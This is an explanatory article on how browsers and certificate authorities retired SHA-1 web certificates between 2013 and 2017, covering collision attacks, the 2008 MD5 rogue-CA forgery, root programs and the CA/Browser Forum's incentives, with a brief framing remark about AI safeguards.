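# The retirement of SHA-1 web certificates, and whether AI has comparable choke points

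## What did SHA-1 do in a web certificate, and who decided which certificates were trusted?

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any length into a short fixed-length fingerprint. It dates from 1995, and by the early 2010s it was used in the signatures on most web certificates, the small files that let a browser tell a bank's real website from an impostor's. Between 2013 and 2017, Microsoft, Google, Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and an industry body called the CA/Browser Forum set end dates for SHA-1 certificates, showed warnings on sites that still used them, and finally refused them. Google's engineers explained why in *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (Chromium Blog, 2014). Cryptographers had known since at least 2005 that SHA-1 was weak, they wrote, and the web had to stop using it by the time anyone demonstrated an attack in public.

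The retirement of SHA-1 bears on AI policy because AI developers also rely on safeguards and safety tests, and researchers sometimes show that one of these does not work. It is far from obvious who could then make everybody stop relying on it. On the web, somebody could make everybody stop relying on SHA-1, and the way certificates work explains who and why.

### A visit to an HTTPS site

When somebody opens a bank's website at an address that begins with "https", the server first presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website. The browser and server will encrypt everything they exchange, but encryption doesn't protect the user if the key at the other end belongs to an attacker on the network. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to sign certificates. Before signing, the authority must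 check that the applicant controls the domain name. Google's *how chrome root program keeps users safe* (2023) describes one method, in which the authority gives the applicant a random value to put on the site and then looks for it there.

The authority runs the text of the certificate through a hash function and signs the resulting fingerprint, not the full text. A SHA-1 fingerprint is 160 bits long, or 40 hexadecimal digits. The fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6. If "dog" is changed to "cog", it begins de9f2c7f. So if anyone alters a letter of a signed certificate, the signature no longer matches.

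The browser hashes the contents of the certificate, then uses the authority's public key to check that the signature matches that hash. It also checks the name and the dates, and makes the server prove that it holds the private key that matches the certificate, since anybody can copy a certificate. If everything fits, the browser concludes that the authority signed these contents, although it has only established that the authority signed something with the same hash.

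To decide whether to trust the authority's key, the browser checks the key's own certificate, which a higher authority has signed. In a typical chain, a subordinate authority signs the site's certificate and a root authority signs the subordinate's. The browser repeats the hash-and-signature check at each step until it reaches a root certificate stored on the device. If it finds one, the page loads normally; if not, the visitor gets a warning. Each signature in the chain can use a different hash function (Cloudflare, 2014), so a single chain can mix SHA-1 with its replacement, the SHA-2 family.

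The root authority signs the root certificate with its own key, but the hash function used in that signature does not matter, because browsers trust a root if it is on the list. In *Google Trust Services*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker, Google's own certificate authority explained that trust in a root comes from how the software maker distributes and protects the list, at least in well-designed software. When the Forum voted in 2014 to ban new SHA-1 certificates, it exempted roots.

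### Collisions and second preimages

There are far more possible files than fingerprints, so some different files must have the same fingerprint. A hash function is safe for signatures as long as nobody can find such files. *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) gives the standard example of what happens when someone does. A contractor prepares two documents with the same fingerprint, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The customer signs the $10 version, and the contractor moves the signature to the $10,000 version, where it is still valid because the fingerprints match.

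A *collision* is two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. The attacker needs some $x \neq y$ with $H(x) = H(y)$, and may choose both. Against a perfect 160-bit function this takes about $2^{80}$ attempts. The figure is the square root of the number of fingerprints because every new attempt can match any of the earlier ones. Cryptographers look for shortcuts that need fewer attempts, but these usually give the attacker little control over the parts that differ. Hoffman and Schneier describe an example from early 2005, when researchers constructed two colliding certificates using MD5, an older hash function. The certificates contained different keys but named the same holder, so the collision had no obvious criminal use.

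In a *chosen-prefix collision*, the attacker first picks two different openings, $P$ and $P'$, and then computes endings $M$ and $M'$ such that $H(P \| M) = H(P' \| M')$, where the bars mean "followed by". This is useful to a certificate forger because the openings can contain anything, including two different names. By 2009 researchers had used such a collision against MD5 to create a false certificate authority. In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin produced the first one for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They built two identity certificates for PGP, an email encryption system, one with the attacker's name and one with the victim's, so that anyone who vouched for the attacker's certificate also unknowingly vouched for the victim's.

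A *second preimage* is much harder to find than a collision. The attacker starts from data somebody else has fixed, such as a certificate a bank already uses, and must find different data with the same fingerprint. Each attempt has to match that one fingerprint, so finding a second preimage for a perfect 160-bit function takes about $2^{160}$ attempts, some $10^{24}$ times as many as finding a collision does.

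People confused these attacks even during the retirement. Grooten (2016), in *How broken is SHA-1 really?*, argued that forging a certificate was orders of magnitude harder than finding a collision, because the forger would have to match the hash of a given certificate. That would be a second-preimage attack, but a forger can more easily design a harmless certificate and a malicious one together, with the same hash, and order the harmless one himself. Grooten was right that a plain collision would not be enough, but the relevant attack was a chosen-prefix collision.

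### Authorities, auditors and root programs

Certificate authorities are companies, government bodies and a few non-profits, and most of them sell certificates for a living. Their number matters because nearly every one can vouch for nearly every website, even if the site's owner has never dealt with it, so choosing a careful authority doesn't protect an owner from the careless ones. In 2011 a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, led to a fraudulent certificate that somebody used to spy on 300,000 Gmail users in Iran (The Register, 2011).

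Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities their software trusts through root programs, each with its own rules and list of trusted authorities. Microsoft (2015) required an authority to apply, pass an audit and sign a contract. It charged no fee, decided at its sole discretion, and could reject an applicant "for any reason or no reason at all". Authorities on the list had to submit a new audit every year, and Microsoft said it would exclude any that broke its technical requirements. Mozilla runs its program more openly, changing its policy only after public consultation and allowing appeals, but it also decides for itself which authorities to trust.

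The audits follow either the WebTrust criteria, which come from the American and Canadian accounting institutes, or those of ETSI, a European standards body. The authority hires the auditor. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) says that the traditional reports provide valuable independent assurance but show little of the controls and tests behind an auditor's conclusion. For audit periods starting from July 2027, Mozilla will require a more detailed report, which it can ask to see.

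Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs of issued certificates, provides a check that does not depend on auditors. An authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, and anyone can then search the log for certificates that should not have been issued. A log's operator cannot remove or change an entry unnoticed, because hashes link the entries and outsiders compare those hashes. The timestamp is also useful because the authority can write any start date it chooses inside the certificate. But logging was still optional for most certificates while browsers were retiring SHA-1.

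### The CA/Browser Forum

Certificate authorities and browser makers meet in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that votes on common rules. Its main product is the Baseline Requirements, the rules for issuing publicly trusted web certificates, which it first adopted in November 2011. By October 2014 the Forum had 43 authorities as members and six makers of browsers and similar software: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and the Chinese firm behind 360 Browser.

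Under the CA/Browser Forum's bylaws (2014), each member company had one vote, and votes from authorities and browser makers were counted separately. To pass, a proposal needed at least two thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes. Abstentions did not count, and more than half of the active members had to take part. Either group could therefore block a rule that the other supported. If every member voted, opposition from 15 authorities or three browser makers was enough.

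But winning a vote achieved nothing by itself. The same bylaws state that the Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". It also had no corporate status or bank account. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2014) states on its opening page that certificate authorities need not follow the rules until software suppliers adopt and enforce them. When the first version came out, The Register called the requirements meaningless unless others mandated them.

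The Forum relies on root programs to enforce its rules. Mozilla makes compliance with the Baseline Requirements a condition of staying on its list, so a certificate authority that ignores a Forum vote risks its place in Firefox. Mozilla's current policy overrides the Forum's rules where the two conflict, and Mozilla explicitly reserves the right to permit fewer algorithms than the Forum does. A browser maker that lost a Forum vote to ban SHA-1 could therefore still ban it through its own root program.

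The Forum was still useful because it gave authorities one rulebook in place of several and gave auditors a text to audit against. But the audit criteria lagged behind the rules. In October 2014 they were still based on the rules as they stood in July 2013, and the Forum had to ask authorities to follow newer versions without waiting for the criteria to be updated.

### Where the choke point lies

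A choke point is a place where a few actors can enforce a rule on everyone by refusing anything that breaks it. For web certificates, the choke point is the software on the visitor's device that accepts or rejects a chain of certificates, which a few companies control.

*Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) examined the 200 most common kinds of client software in a sample of traffic from a large content delivery network, and identified whose root list was used by 77% of them. After adding other widely used software, the paper found that hundreds of programs drew on about a dozen lists, which in turn came from just three root programs, those run by Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. The sample covers ten minutes of one day in April 2021, well after the SHA-1 retirement, so it is only a rough guide to 2014.

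Google is not among the three because Chrome long used the list of whatever operating system it ran on. Chrome began moving to its own list only with version 105, according to Chromium's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*. Even before then, Google controlled the browser's code, so it could add its own checks on top of the borrowed list. Ma and colleagues note that Google later used such checks to reject certificates from Symantec, a major authority, on every platform except Apple's iOS.

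A single large browser can probably force sites to abandon a type of certificate by refusing to accept it. A shop cannot use a certificate that fails for a quarter of its customers, even if other browsers accept it, and a certificate authority cannot sell one. No one else in the system had that power. If a single authority had given up SHA-1, dozens of others could still have signed with it. Site owners could not protect themselves by switching to a modern certificate because, as Grooten pointed out, someone who forged a subordinate authority's SHA-1 certificate could still impersonate their sites. The danger lasted as long as browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates from any authority.

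The choke point is imperfect. Linux distributions and Android base their root lists on Mozilla's, and Ma and colleagues found that some copies were almost two years out of date. The copies can also only mark a root as trusted or untrusted. When Mozilla partly withdrew trust from Symantec's roots, Debian and Ubuntu, two of the main Linux distributions, could not reproduce the partial restriction and ended up trusting some of those roots again.

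## How could a collision forge a certificate, and how close was the attack by 2015?

In 2008 seven researchers created a rogue certificate authority that every common browser trusted. Its certificate carried the signature of a company that had never seen it. They exploited MD5, the older hash function that SHA-1 was replacing. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, described the forgery in detail and held back only the specifics of the collision search, to give authorities time to react. Forging a SHA-1 certificate would require much the same steps.

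### The 2008 forgery

The group needed an authority that still signed with MD5. Over a week they collected more than 100,000 certificates from websites, of which about 30,000 came from authorities that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 of those used MD5, although other researchers had published MD5 collisions four years earlier. RapidSSL, a brand of Verisign, a large authority, had issued 97% of the 9,000.

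The researchers planned to order an ordinary certificate for a domain they controlled and to prepare a rogue certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint. The rogue certificate would name its holder as a certificate authority. RapidSSL would sign the ordinary certificate, and because an authority signs only the fingerprint, the signature would also be valid for the rogue one.

Timing made the attack hard, because an attacker must know the exact openings of both certificates before he starts computing a chosen-prefix collision. He writes the rogue certificate's opening himself, but the authority fills in the serial number and validity dates near the beginning of the ordinary one. The group expected the computation to take up to three days, so they had to know three days ahead which serial number RapidSSL would assign.

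Before 2008 hardly anyone thought this possible. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues recall in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and the Creation of a Rogue CA* that predicting these fields even a day ahead "sounded preposterous". The attack also produced encryption keys too large for many authorities to accept, but researchers had little reason to fix this while prediction seemed impossible. Some authorities knew of the attack and kept using MD5 because they thought it was too difficult to carry out.

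RapidSSL's automated system was very predictable. It issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer confirmed the purchase, so a buyer could choose the certificate's dates to the second. It also numbered certificates in sequence, and usually issued 800 to 1,000 between a Thursday night and a Sunday night. The researchers bought a certificate on a Thursday to see the current serial number, added about 1,000, and computed a collision for the resulting serial number and a particular second on Sunday night.

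A cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles at EPFL, a Swiss university, did most of the search in about 18 hours, and a desktop computer finished it in another 3 to 10 hours. The search produced random-looking collision data that had to go into both certificates without making either one invalid. In the ordinary certificate, the researchers hid it inside the public key, which looks random anyway. The rogue certificate needed a different hiding place because the two certificates had to be identical after the collision. Everything that made the rogue one different, including its own key and the flag marking its holder as an authority, therefore had to come before the collision data. The researchers put that data, and everything they had to copy from the end of the ordinary certificate, into a comment field that browsers ignore.

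On Sunday evening the researchers bought certificates, trying to bring the counter within one of the target about 30 seconds before the chosen moment. If no other customer ordered a certificate in that time, the researchers' next request would get the predicted number. The attempt failed on the first three weekends because a certificate came a second late or another customer took the number. On the fourth weekend, RapidSSL issued certificate number 643015 at the planned second. The researchers copied its signature into the rogue certificate, where it was also valid.

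They had spent $657 on certificates. RapidSSL charged $45 but allowed 20 free reissues, which brought the price of a request down to $2.25.

With the rogue certificate, the researchers could have signed a certificate for any website, including sites that used a different authority or a better hash function. A criminal would still have had to divert visitors to a false copy of the site, for example by exploiting flaws in the domain name system. Revoking the rogue certificate would have been difficult, because browsers got the address of a revocation server from the certificate itself, and this one had no room for it. The researchers made the certificate harmless by setting its validity dates in August 2004, so that browsers treated it as expired, and they kept its private key secret. They also hid their names from the company most directly affected, because they feared it would seek an injunction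 to stop the announcement.

### Why the forger needs a new signature

To use a collision, a forger has to design both certificates himself, so he can't exploit a certificate that a bank already uses. Sotirov and colleagues therefore told websites with MD5 certificates that they didn't need to do anything.

In August 2014, Bruce Morton of Entrust, a certificate authority, argued that browsers could safely let old SHA-1 certificates expire once authorities stopped signing with SHA-1. He was replying to a Google engineer's post, *Intent to Deprecate* (Sleevi, 2014), which proposed that Chrome show warnings on sites with long-lived SHA-1 certificates. Microsoft had already told authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016. Morton said that after that date only a second preimage would be a threat, and that nobody expected one before the last SHA-1 certificates expired in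 2019. He therefore saw no value in the warnings.

Sleevi replied that a browser cannot reliably tell when an authority signed a certificate. He regularly saw authorities write false start dates, sometimes for compatibility with computers whose clocks were slightly off and sometimes to avoid a browser's checks. A forger can also choose the rogue certificate's dates himself, as the 2008 group did. Morton was right about the cryptography, but his plan depended on every authority stopping on time, and a forgery made before the deadline would keep working for as long as browsers accepted SHA-1.

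### Random serial numbers

An authority can make the attack harder by picking each serial number at random when it issues the certificate. The forger then has to guess the number before computing the collision. If the number contains $n$ random bits, a guess succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$.

The Baseline Requirements at first recommended at least 20 random bits in the serial number, and from 2016 they required 64. With 20 bits there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible serial numbers. A forger who computed one collision a day, roughly the pace of the PlayStation cluster, and made one request for each would need about 2,900 years on average. He could shorten this by sending many requests for the same collision, but they would all need the same timestamp because the dates must match too. If he got a thousand requests into the right second, his chance would rise to about one in a thousand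 per collision, and the expected time would fall to about three years, or less than two weeks with a hundred such clusters. So 20 bits would stop a small group, but perhaps not a government if the authority failed to notice a thousand simultaneous requests.

Using 64 bits gives about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible numbers, some 18 trillion times as many. The same forger, with one cluster and a thousand requests for each collision, would need about 50 trillion years.

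The random bits must come before the collision data, because the forger can copy anything the authority adds after that data into the rogue certificate unchanged, and the fingerprints will still match. The serial number is a good place for them only because the designers of the certificate format happened to put it near the start. Sotirov and colleagues called the measure a band-aid and urged authorities to abandon MD5.

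Browser makers also could not count on every authority to follow the rule on random serial numbers. In October 2015, Sleevi (2015) told the CA/Browser Forum in *Ballot 152* that a number of authorities and their subordinates were not following it properly. A forger can choose where to buy a certificate, so he needs only one authority that numbers its certificates predictably.

### How long MD5 lasted

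Verisign stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates as soon as the researchers announced the forgery, and promised to stop using it for all website certificates by the end of January 2009. By June 2009 the researchers judged that the major certificate authorities had moved away from MD5, and published their code.

Browsers took much longer to stop accepting MD5. In Sleevi's chronology, researchers first showed it to be weak in 1995, broke it for most purposes in 2004 and publicly exploited it to obtain a fraudulent certificate in 2008. Chrome dropped it only in December 2011, slightly after Apple's iOS.

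Sleevi attributed the delay to MD5's widespread use and to the disadvantage of being one of the first browsers to refuse it. About 5% of the internet still used MD5 when Chrome removed it, and it was much more common in the security products that companies install on their own networks. Some of those products stopped working, which surprised the people who relied on them.

Attackers have also used MD5 collisions. Stevens's *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks* lists among the technique's applications a false Windows update that spread the espionage malware Flame. The attack targeted Microsoft's software updates, not web certificates, but it shows that someone outside academia was able and willing to carry out a collision attack.

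### SHA-1 from 2005 to 2015

Finding a collision in SHA-1 should take about $2^{80}$ operations, because its fingerprint is 160 bits long. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) found a method that needed fewer than $2^{69}$, making it at least 2,048 times faster than brute force. The security writer Bruce Schneier commented in *SHA-1 Broken* that the result "pretty much puts a bullet into SHA-1" for digital signatures. Nobody could run the attack, though, because $2^{69}$ is about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, far more than any academic group could perform.

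Researchers practised on weakened versions instead. SHA-1 processes each block of a message in 80 steps, and between 2006 and 2011 successive teams produced collisions for versions with 64, 70, 73 and 75 steps. Estimates of the work needed to attack the full function fell less steadily. In 2009 one group announced an attack requiring $2^{52}$ operations, but later withdrew it. In 2013 Marc Stevens, one of the 2008 forgers, published an attack that he estimated would take $2^{61}$ operations, 256 times fewer than the 2005 estimate.

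In October 2015, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin reported in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* that they had broken all 80 steps of the function's inner component, using about $2^{57.5}$ operations. The result is known as "The SHAppening". The computation took ten days on 64 graphics cards, and renting the same computing power from Amazon would have cost about $2,000.

To hash a file, SHA-1 cuts it into blocks $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ and feeds them one at a time into this component, called the compression function $h$. After each block, $h$ updates a 160-bit internal state:

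$$c_i = h(c_{i-1}, m_i)$$

The last state is the fingerprint. The SHA-1 standard fixes the starting state $c_0$, so an attacker looking for a real collision can vary only the blocks. In a *freestart collision*, the attacker can also choose the starting states. Stevens and colleagues found two different blocks, with two slightly different starting states, for which $h$ gives the same result.

The freestart collision could not be used to forge a certificate, because a browser always starts from the state in the standard. The two published blocks do not produce the same fingerprint from that state, and there is no known general way to turn a freestart collision into a real one. The result still mattered because the mathematical argument for SHA-1's security depends on nobody being able to find collisions in the compression function, even with a free choice of starting state. It also let the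 researchers measure how fast graphics cards ran this kind of attack.

They estimated from those measurements and the 2013 attack that a full SHA-1 collision would take 49 to 78 days on 512 graphics cards, or cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time. The best-known public forecast had predicted a higher cost even for 2018.

Jesse Walker of Intel had made that forecast in 2012, and Schneier published it in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* Walker started from an early version of Stevens's attack, which needed $2^{60}$ operations, and assumed that processors would double in power every 18 months while Amazon's rental prices stayed the same. On those assumptions, a collision would cost about $2.8 million in 2012, $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018. Walker called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned that it left out graphics cards, which could make the attack cheaper.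 Readers soon found other problems. One calculated that Walker had overestimated the cost of each SHA-1 operation by a factor of about 60, which would lower the estimate. Another pointed out that the machine Amazon rented for four cents an hour was far weaker than the 32-core server he had assumed, which would raise it. According to Stevens and colleagues, these rough figures still helped to set the industry's timetable for leaving SHA-1.

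### What a forgery would have cost

The $75,000 to $120,000 would have bought only a plain collision, and forging a certificate required a chosen-prefix collision. Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) reported that a well-funded attacker could now feasibly impersonate a site with a SHA-1 certificate, but the best published method for a chosen-prefix collision still took about $2^{77}$ operations. This is $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as many as the plain collision. At the same price per operation, it would have cost roughly $5 billion to $8 billion. The MD5 forgery had needed only about $2^{51}$ operations.

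On the public evidence, nobody could forge a SHA-1 web certificate at a practical price in 2015. It was much less clear how long this would last. Between 2006 and 2009, researchers had reduced the work needed for an MD5 chosen-prefix collision from $2^{49}$ operations to $2^{39}$, about a thousandfold. *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY* (Jovanovic, 2015) compares the two functions' histories. Eight years passed between the first freestart collisions for MD5 and the first true collision, but nobody knew how to construct a true one in the meantime. The method for SHA-1 already existed, and somebody only had to pay for the computation. Researchers produced a plain SHA-1 collision in 2017 and a chosen-prefix collision in 2020.

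Stevens and colleagues concluded that the plan to stop accepting SHA-1 in 2017 might be too slow. They also opposed a pending proposal to let authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year, and its sponsors later withdrew it. In October 2015, Netcraft counted nearly a million SHA-1 certificates in use, and authorities had issued more than 120,000 of them that year.

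## Why did certificate authorities keep issuing SHA-1 certificates after the weakness was known?

NIST, the American standards institute that published SHA-1 in 1995, recommended moving away from it in 2005. Eight years later, certificate authorities still used it in more than 98% of the certificates they issued worldwide, according to a Microsoft announcement quoted in *Microsoft, RC4 and SHA-1* (2013), an email from Joe St Sauver that West forwarded. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) found SHA-256, the main replacement, in only 1.86% of valid certificates in February 2014, up from less than half that share four months earlier.

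The CA/Browser Forum's rules still allowed SHA-1 certificates, and customers still asked for them, even though the authorities agreed that SHA-1 had to go. Hall (2014), in *Google decision to impose a negative UI for SHA-1 certificates*, recalled that everyone at the Forum's February 2014 meeting supported eliminating it. Hall represented Trend Micro, a security company that also sold certificates.

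### A condition with no date

When the CA/Browser Forum adopted the first Baseline Requirements in November 2011, it added a footnote about SHA-1 instead of setting an end date. The footnote allowed SHA-1 until SHA-256 had wide support in browsers used by "a substantial portion of relying-parties worldwide". Relying parties are the people who depend on a certificate, mostly visitors to websites. The Forum didn't specify how large a portion was substantial, who would measure it, or how quickly authorities had to stop once the condition was met, so an auditor could hardly have failed anyone for breaking the rule.

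Google and the certificate authorities read the footnote's condition differently. Ryan Sleevi, the Google engineer who proposed Chrome's warnings in 2014, wrote that Google had hoped authorities would stop issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2012. Every current browser could handle SHA-256 by then. The authorities pointed to people using old versions of Windows XP that could not handle it, and nothing in the footnote showed they were wrong.

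The Forum chose not to set a deadline for SHA-1, although the same document set firm dates for other changes. Certificates expiring after 2013 had to use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. The Forum also told authorities to revoke, on 1 October 2016, any remaining certificates they had sold for names such as "mail", which mean something only inside a company's own network.

Mozilla also set no end date in its own policy, accepting SHA-1 until a collision attack became practical. That condition was easier to check than "a substantial portion", but it would take effect only once an attack existed, and websites would then have had to replace their certificates in a hurry.

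Dates did not guarantee compliance either. Mozilla wrote to the certificate authorities in January 2013 to remind them of the Baseline Requirements. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2013-12-19 Minutes* (2013), Sleevi said that almost all of them had reported breaking the rules in some way, and that probably half had asked for extensions. By 2014 Mozilla had also spent five years trying to get rid of 1,024-bit keys. Still, an authority that misses a date has to admit it and ask for more time. The SHA-1 footnote set no date, so no authority had to do this.

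### The competition problem

In August 2014 Sleevi gave a commercial reason for the delay. He wrote that a certificate authority (CA) that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates was "just giving customers to any other CA that will".

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that authorities A and B have 100 customers each, and that each customer is worth 1. Twenty of A's customers and twenty of B's want SHA-1 certificates and will move to the other authority if they can't get them. As long as either authority sells SHA-1 certificates, both face an expected loss of 10 from a possible forgery, because a forger needs only one authority and the scandal would hurt the whole industry. If both stop, the reluctant customers have nowhere else to go and accept SHA-2.

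| | B keeps selling SHA-1 | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps selling SHA-1 | A gets 90, B gets 90 | A gets 110, B gets 70 |
| A stops | A gets 70, B gets 110 | A gets 100, B gets 100 |

If B keeps selling, A gets 90 by doing the same and 70 by stopping. If B stops, A gets 110 by selling and 100 by stopping. So whatever B does, A does better by selling, and the same is true for B. Both keep selling and get 90 each, although they would get 100 each if both stopped. An authority that stopped alone wouldn't even reduce its own risk.

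Remarks from a certificate authority and a browser maker fit this explanation. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 31 Meeting in Mountain View, California* (2014), Ben Wilson of DigiCert asked for a strict rule enforced by software, so that authorities would not have to police one another and nobody could undercut it. Brian Smith of Mozilla said that if browsers insisted on SHA-2, customers would stop asking authorities for SHA-1. In the table, the forty reluctant customers would then have no reason to move, and A would lose nothing by stopping.

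But competition can't be the whole explanation, because an authority that only feared being undercut should have welcomed a rule that bound its competitors too. The authorities had a forum in which to adopt one. According to Sleevi, they repeatedly rejected even a mild version, under which every authority would have offered new customers SHA-256 by default and sold SHA-1 only to those who asked for it.

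Their refusal makes more sense if they thought a forgery was very unlikely, or that somebody else would bear the loss. Without the expected loss of 10, each authority in the table gets 100 when both keep selling SHA-1 certificates. When both stop, each gets 100 minus the cost of helping reluctant customers switch, so neither has a reason to want a common rule. A forgery would mainly have hurt websites and their visitors. The CA/Browser Forum's rules allowed authorities to sign with SHA-1, and let those that followed the rules disclaim liability to both groups, though not to browser makers.

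### Old computers and no public break

The authorities' most concrete objection was that some people's devices could not read certificates that used SHA-2, the replacement for SHA-1. Windows XP needed Service Pack 3, a free update, to use SHA-2 (InfoQ, *Microsoft to Stop Honoring SHA1 Certificates for SSL and Code Signing*, 2013). Richard Wang of WoSign, a Chinese authority, told the CA/Browser Forum in February 2014 that four million people in China still used Service Pack 2. Rick Andrews of Symantec had heard from a colleague in Japan that many older mobile phones there had the same problem. He knew of no significant group of affected users in the United States or Europe.

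Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies' sites, had the same worry. It gave its customers three-year SHA-1 certificates, and its engineer Nick Sullivan said that a large percentage of those sites' visitors used Service Pack 2. Sleevi put the share at 1% or less and pointed out that Twitter had already switched. Sullivan replied that it was much higher for some sites. They could both have been right, since Service Pack 2 users could be 1% of all visitors but a much larger share of a particular site's visitors in China. But Service Pack 3 had been available for six years, and anyone who still hadn't installed it was unlikely to do so in the next few months, so waiting a little longer would not have helped much.

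Smith suggested that a site could hold two certificates and send the SHA-1 one only to old software, which the server could identify because newer browsers can tell it which algorithms they support. This would have let modern browsers refuse SHA-1 without cutting off people with old computers. Some large content delivery companies could already do it, but Sleevi warned that ordinary server software made it difficult.

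Some authorities also doubted that the problem was urgent. On a CA/Browser Forum call in December 2013, Rich Smith of Comodo, one of the larger authorities, described the weakness as "really a theoretical security concern", at least for the immediate future. Andrews disagreed. He said that everyone would be inconvenienced if somebody announced an effective collision attack a month later, so the Forum should base its decision on security rather than customers' convenience. In August 2014, Wilson was still arguing that nobody had broken SHA-1, "at least publicly".

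Wilson was correct on the public evidence, since the first public SHA-1 collision was more than two years away. Sleevi answered that the makers of the Flame malware had used an MD5 collision method unknown to public researchers. He wrote that SHA-1 was not yet as easy to attack as MD5, but that this was irrelevant to whether the web needed to move. Chrome did not drop MD5 until three years after the rogue certificate of 2008, so waiting for a public break of SHA-1 would have been risky.

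Much of the February meeting was about more ordinary business problems. Dean Coclin of Symantec said customers wanted three-year certificates, not one-year ones. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign found it hard to price an 18-month or 20-month certificate, which authorities would have to sell if all SHA-1 certificates had to expire on the same day. He also said customers feared anything but SHA-1. Andrews was worried about refunds. If a customer bought a three-year SHA-2 certificate and it didn't work, Symantec gave them a three-year SHA-1 certificate and told them they would probably have to switch back eventually. This was convenient for the customer and Symantec, but it put another long-lived SHA-1 certificate on the web.

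Sleevi objected that this shifted the burden to browser makers. He told the CA/Browser Forum that when a site stops working, users complain to the browser maker or on social media, not to the site's owner. An authority could therefore sell a certificate in 2014 that was certain to fail in 2017, and somebody else would get most of the complaints.

### What Google's logs showed

Google could see the results in its Certificate Transparency logs, which contained every certificate that Google had come across or that others had submitted. Sleevi published these figures in August 2014:

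| SHA-1 certificates valid past | Share of all certificates seen 2012–2013 | Share of all certificates seen 2012–2014 | Who issued 92% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of 2016 | 9.6% | About 14% | About 12 organisations |
| The start of 2017 | 4.13% | About 6.2% | About 7 organisations |

The second group is part of the first. Both include certificates that were no longer in use, because a log keeps everything.

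The share of certificates running past the start of 2016 would have grown even if the authorities had changed nothing, because a three-year certificate from 2012 expires in 2015 and one from 2013 expires in 2016. Sleevi took the increase as a sign that authorities were speeding up their use of SHA-1, but the figures don't quite show that. They do show that the authorities as a group had not switched to SHA-2, or shortened their SHA-1 certificates, fast enough to offset the growth.

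Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert raised a different objection, writing that customers often replace certificates early and that most of those due to expire in 2016 or later would be gone well before 2016. That was plausible for attentive customers, but Sleevi was more worried about the others, because site owners tended to ignore emails from their certificate authority. Hundreds of thousands of sites had failed to make a trivial fix when browser makers tried to retire 1,024-bit keys.

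Without a further rule, SHA-1 certificates could have remained valid for years. The Baseline Requirements allowed certificates to last five years until April 2015, and generally 39 months after that. A certificate issued in March 2015 could run until March 2020, and one issued on the last day of 2015 could run until the spring of 2019.

The problem was more manageable because only a dozen organisations issued nearly all the long-lived SHA-1 certificates, so a browser maker could contact each of them. A policy change at even one could have a large effect. Netcraft found that Go Daddy alone had issued more than 61% of the new SHA-256 certificates in early 2014.

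Browser makers could not easily punish the largest authorities. Removing one from a browser's trusted list would also have broken the sites of its SHA-2 customers, and users would have blamed the browser. Threatening to reject only SHA-1 certificates was much more precise. Promises from the twelve largest authorities would not have been enough for security either, because the other 8% of certificates came from smaller issuers.

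### Microsoft's dates

On 12 November 2013, Microsoft set the first firm deadlines. It told the certificate authorities in its root program to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites and software signing after 1 January 2016, and said Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates, even unexpired ones, on 1 January 2017 (Microsoft, 2013). The policy also covered other certificates under the program's roots, such as those for secure email, but not private systems that companies ran for themselves (Albertson, *Guidance on Microsoft SHA1 Deprecation Policy*, 2014).

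Microsoft explained its reasoning by comparing SHA-1 with MD5. *Security Advisory 2880823* (Peteroy, 2013) listed the attacks on each function and concluded that SHA-1 seemed to be on a similar path to MD5.

The second date mattered more for competition, because customers would have little reason to buy a certificate that Windows refused, whoever sold it.

In early 2014, Microsoft's deadline was still three years away, and its *SHA1 Deprecation Policy* did not forbid authorities to sell certificates that expired after it. A reader had already commented under the policy that the deadline implied authorities should stop selling three-year SHA-1 certificates at once. The reader wrote that few could switch that quickly and asked whether Microsoft would reconsider. At the February meeting, Wayne Thayer of Go Daddy proposed a ban, from January 2015, on new SHA-1 certificates that ran past the start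 of 2017. Andrews preferred to keep selling them and warn the buyers. Smith said it made no sense to sell customers something that the seller knew would stop working in two years.

Microsoft could also still change its policy, which it planned to review in July 2015, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft plans upgrade to SHA-2 crypto hash for issuing certs*. It would consider whether experts still thought SHA-1 was resistant to preimage attacks, in which an attacker has to match a given fingerprint, and whether a significant part of the world's systems, such as embedded devices that nobody could update, still couldn't use SHA-2.

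Both tests were poor. Forging a certificate requires a chosen-prefix collision, which is far easier to find than a preimage, so SHA-1 could still have passed the first test on the day somebody forged a certificate. The second test gave an authority that wanted more time a reason not to hurry its customers, because the case for postponing the deadline was stronger if fewer customers had moved by July 2015.

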